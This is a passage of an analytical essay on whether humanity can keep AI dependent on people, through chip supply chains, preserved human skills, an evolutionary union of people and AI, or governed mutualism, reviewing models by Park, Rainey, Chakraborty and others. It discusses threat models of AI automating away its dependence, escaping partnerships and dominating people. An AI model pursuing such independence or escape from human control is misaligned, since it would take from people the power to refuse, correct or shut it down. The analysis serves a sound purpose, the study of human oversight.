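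Countries would need to agree to keep AI dependent on people. If only one country kept people in its chip plants, AI companies could buy chips from another. Vermeer and colleagues find few, if any, broad restrictions on robots that a country could adopt without risking its competitiveness, and they want the United States to counter China's efforts to dominate robotics. They add that inspectors might struggle to check so many robots, and that companies could design robots that met the wording of a ban but defeated its purpose.

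In *The Silicon Leash*, the blogger dnhkng thinks the chip supply chain could restrain AI without any such law. Only one company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and it depends on more than 5,000 suppliers. If AI put most people out of work, demand could collapse and this supply chain could fail, so AI would need a working human economy. That gives AI a good reason to avoid a sudden collapse, but AI could still automate the suppliers gradually. AI companies could also replace consumers as the main source of demand for chips.

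### Whether people could still refuse

AI's dependence on people gives them power over it only if they can get by if they stop working for it. If farms and hospitals could no longer run without AI, a strike that shut it down might harm people more than it harmed the AI.

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, model how people could lose the skills they would need. H is people's skill, D is the share of work they delegate to AI, and K is AI's ability. All three run from 0 to 1. If everyone delegates the same share, the equations are

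dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

dD/dt = γ(K − H)D(1 − D) + δD²(1 − D).

In the first equation, people gain skill by practising the work they still do, at a rate set by α, and forget the work they delegate, at a rate set by β. The constant ε, set at 0.01, lets them start to relearn a skill they have completely lost. In the second equation, people delegate more when AI is better than they are, at a rate set by γ, and when others delegate, at a rate set by δ.

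As long as AI is less able than a fully skilled person, two outcomes are stable. People either do all the work and keep their skill, or delegate all of it and lose their skill. As AI improves, a smaller disturbance is enough to move them from the first to the second.

Park and colleagues also simulated 100 people whose behaviour varied by chance. Skill stayed above 0.80 while AI's ability was below 0.80. It was 0.59 when AI's ability reached 0.85, 0.16 at 0.90 and less than 0.05 at 0.95. Skill fell most steeply when AI's ability was about 0.85, or between 0.82 and 0.92 under other assumptions. On tests of general knowledge, programming, medicine and law, GPT-4 averaged 0.86 relative to human experts in 2023, and GPT-4.1 averaged 0.96 in 2025. AI would therefore have passed the threshold years ago, although Park and colleagues caution that tests may overstate how well it does real work.

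There is good evidence that people can lose skills this way. Park and colleagues cite a study in which students who had practised with GPT-4 scored 17% lower than other students on an exam without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers caused no such drop. In another study they cite, 19 experienced doctors used AI for 12 weeks to look for growths in the bowel, and their detection rate without it then fell by 21%. They also drew on studies of satellite navigation and airline pilots. However, they fitted the forgetting rate to a single figure from each study, and a straight line would have fitted just as well, so these matches are not evidence that skill collapses at a threshold.

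Their larger test used mathematics scores from 15 countries between 2003 and 2022, with internet use as a proxy for delegation. The model accounted for about 95% of the variation in scores, but this is less impressive than it sounds because scores differed much more between countries than they changed over time. The pandemic and changes in teaching could also explain some of the decline. Park and colleagues accept that the threshold is hypothetical and that nobody has observed it.

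Their claim that the loss would be practically irreversible is also doubtful. The first equation implies that people who stopped using AI would take about 4.6/α to go from no skill to half of full skill. The mathematics scores gave an α of 0.013. If that is a yearly rate, the recovery would take about 350 years, yet schools teach children mathematics from almost nothing in about a decade. A society can keep teachers and textbooks for a skill that most people no longer use, whereas a species has no record of a lost gene. The claim is more plausible for the unwritten skills of chip production, because nobody could teach them once the last skilled workers had retired.

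Regular practice would slow the loss of skill. In the simulation, with AI's ability at 0.9, requiring people to do 20% of tasks without AI raised their skill from 0.16 to 0.31. Requiring 40% raised it to 0.53, still only about half of full skill. The US aviation regulator has a mild version of this policy, recommending that pilots fly by hand more often. People could also put the time AI saves them into other skills, but in the model this helps only until AI becomes good at those too.

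People who wanted to be able to refuse would most need to practise growing food, treating patients and repairing power and water systems. Vermeer and colleagues warn that after an attack by hijacked robots, trained repair workers might be scarce because robots had been doing the repairs. Reserving such work for people would keep them in practice and keep AI dependent on them. It would help much less if they wore cameras and earpieces and followed an AI's instructions, as in Cotra's example, because the AI would still depend on their labour but they might not know how to do the work without it.

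### Binding people and AI together

If people are going to depend on AI, they might be safer if AI also depended on them. In 2025 the biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg asked whether people and AI could become a single evolutionary individual, meaning a unit that reproduces and evolves as a whole. They compared this to the origin of complex cells, when two kinds of microbe merged. One gave rise to the nucleus, which controls the cell, and the other became the mitochondria, which supply its energy and can no longer live alone. *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, 2025) describes a human version in which people would provide reproduction and energy while AI handled information.

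Natural selection could act on people and AI as a unit only if children inherited their parents' AI as well as their genes. Rainey (2023) suggests in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* that parents' AI devices could pass their algorithms to devices assigned to the children. If some combinations of people and AI left more descendants than others, selection could gradually make each partner more dependent on the other.

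This kind of union would hold only while AI needed people for reproduction and energy, and robots that built chips and power stations could supply both. Rainey's *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (2026) also considers AI that copies itself and forms partnerships with people, but such an AI would keep some autonomy and could presumably leave. As a biological example of escape, the paper describes some cancers in dogs and Tasmanian devils that began as the cells of one animal and now spread from animal to animal as independent lineages. Selection would also be slow, and even Lee's median forecast of fifty years for self-sufficient AI allows only about two human generations.

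A successful union might not be good for people either. Mitochondria survive, but they have lost most of their genes and the nucleus controls them. Rainey warns that people could also end up in "an essential but subordinate role", and that having created AI would not protect them. Hochberg is less worried, because in earlier transitions of this kind the parts often lost their autonomy, but the transitions led to more complex and stable forms of life. However, the stability is that of the whole, and people might reasonably object to becoming one of its parts.

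Chakraborty (2026), in *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence*, proposes a looser arrangement, "conditional mutualism under governance", in which people and AI would remain separate and institutions would keep the exchange fair and reversible. Chakraborty assumes that AI will continue to need people and their institutions for data, energy, maintenance, legal permission and public acceptance.

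Chakraborty simulated a simplified version of this arrangement from 1,225 starting points. About 52% led to coexistence, 41% to domination by AI and 7% to a lasting state with little benefit. Domination was more likely when AI was more developed at the start. An index of coexistence reached 0.99 with moderate governance, but 0.32 with none and 0.35 with too much. Chakraborty did not estimate the model's numbers from real societies, so these percentages are not forecasts.

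The full model scores how well a person and an AI suit each other by averaging two numbers between 0 and 1. The first measures how well the AI's services match the person's needs, and the second measures how well the person's services match the AI's needs. Both compare the mix of services but almost ignore the amounts, so the score cannot show an AI gradually losing its need for people. Suppose an AI needs 3 units of repair and 4 of data, and a person supplies them in the same proportion. The second number is then about 1. If robots took over 99% of both jobs, the AI would need only 0.03 units of repair and 0.04 of data from people, but the second number would still be about 1.

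The simulations don't include such a change either, and Chakraborty leaves changes in dependence to future work. If robots took over energy supply and maintenance, and AI no longer needed people's data, it would need people only for legal permission and public acceptance. It would need those only while people could withhold something else it wanted.
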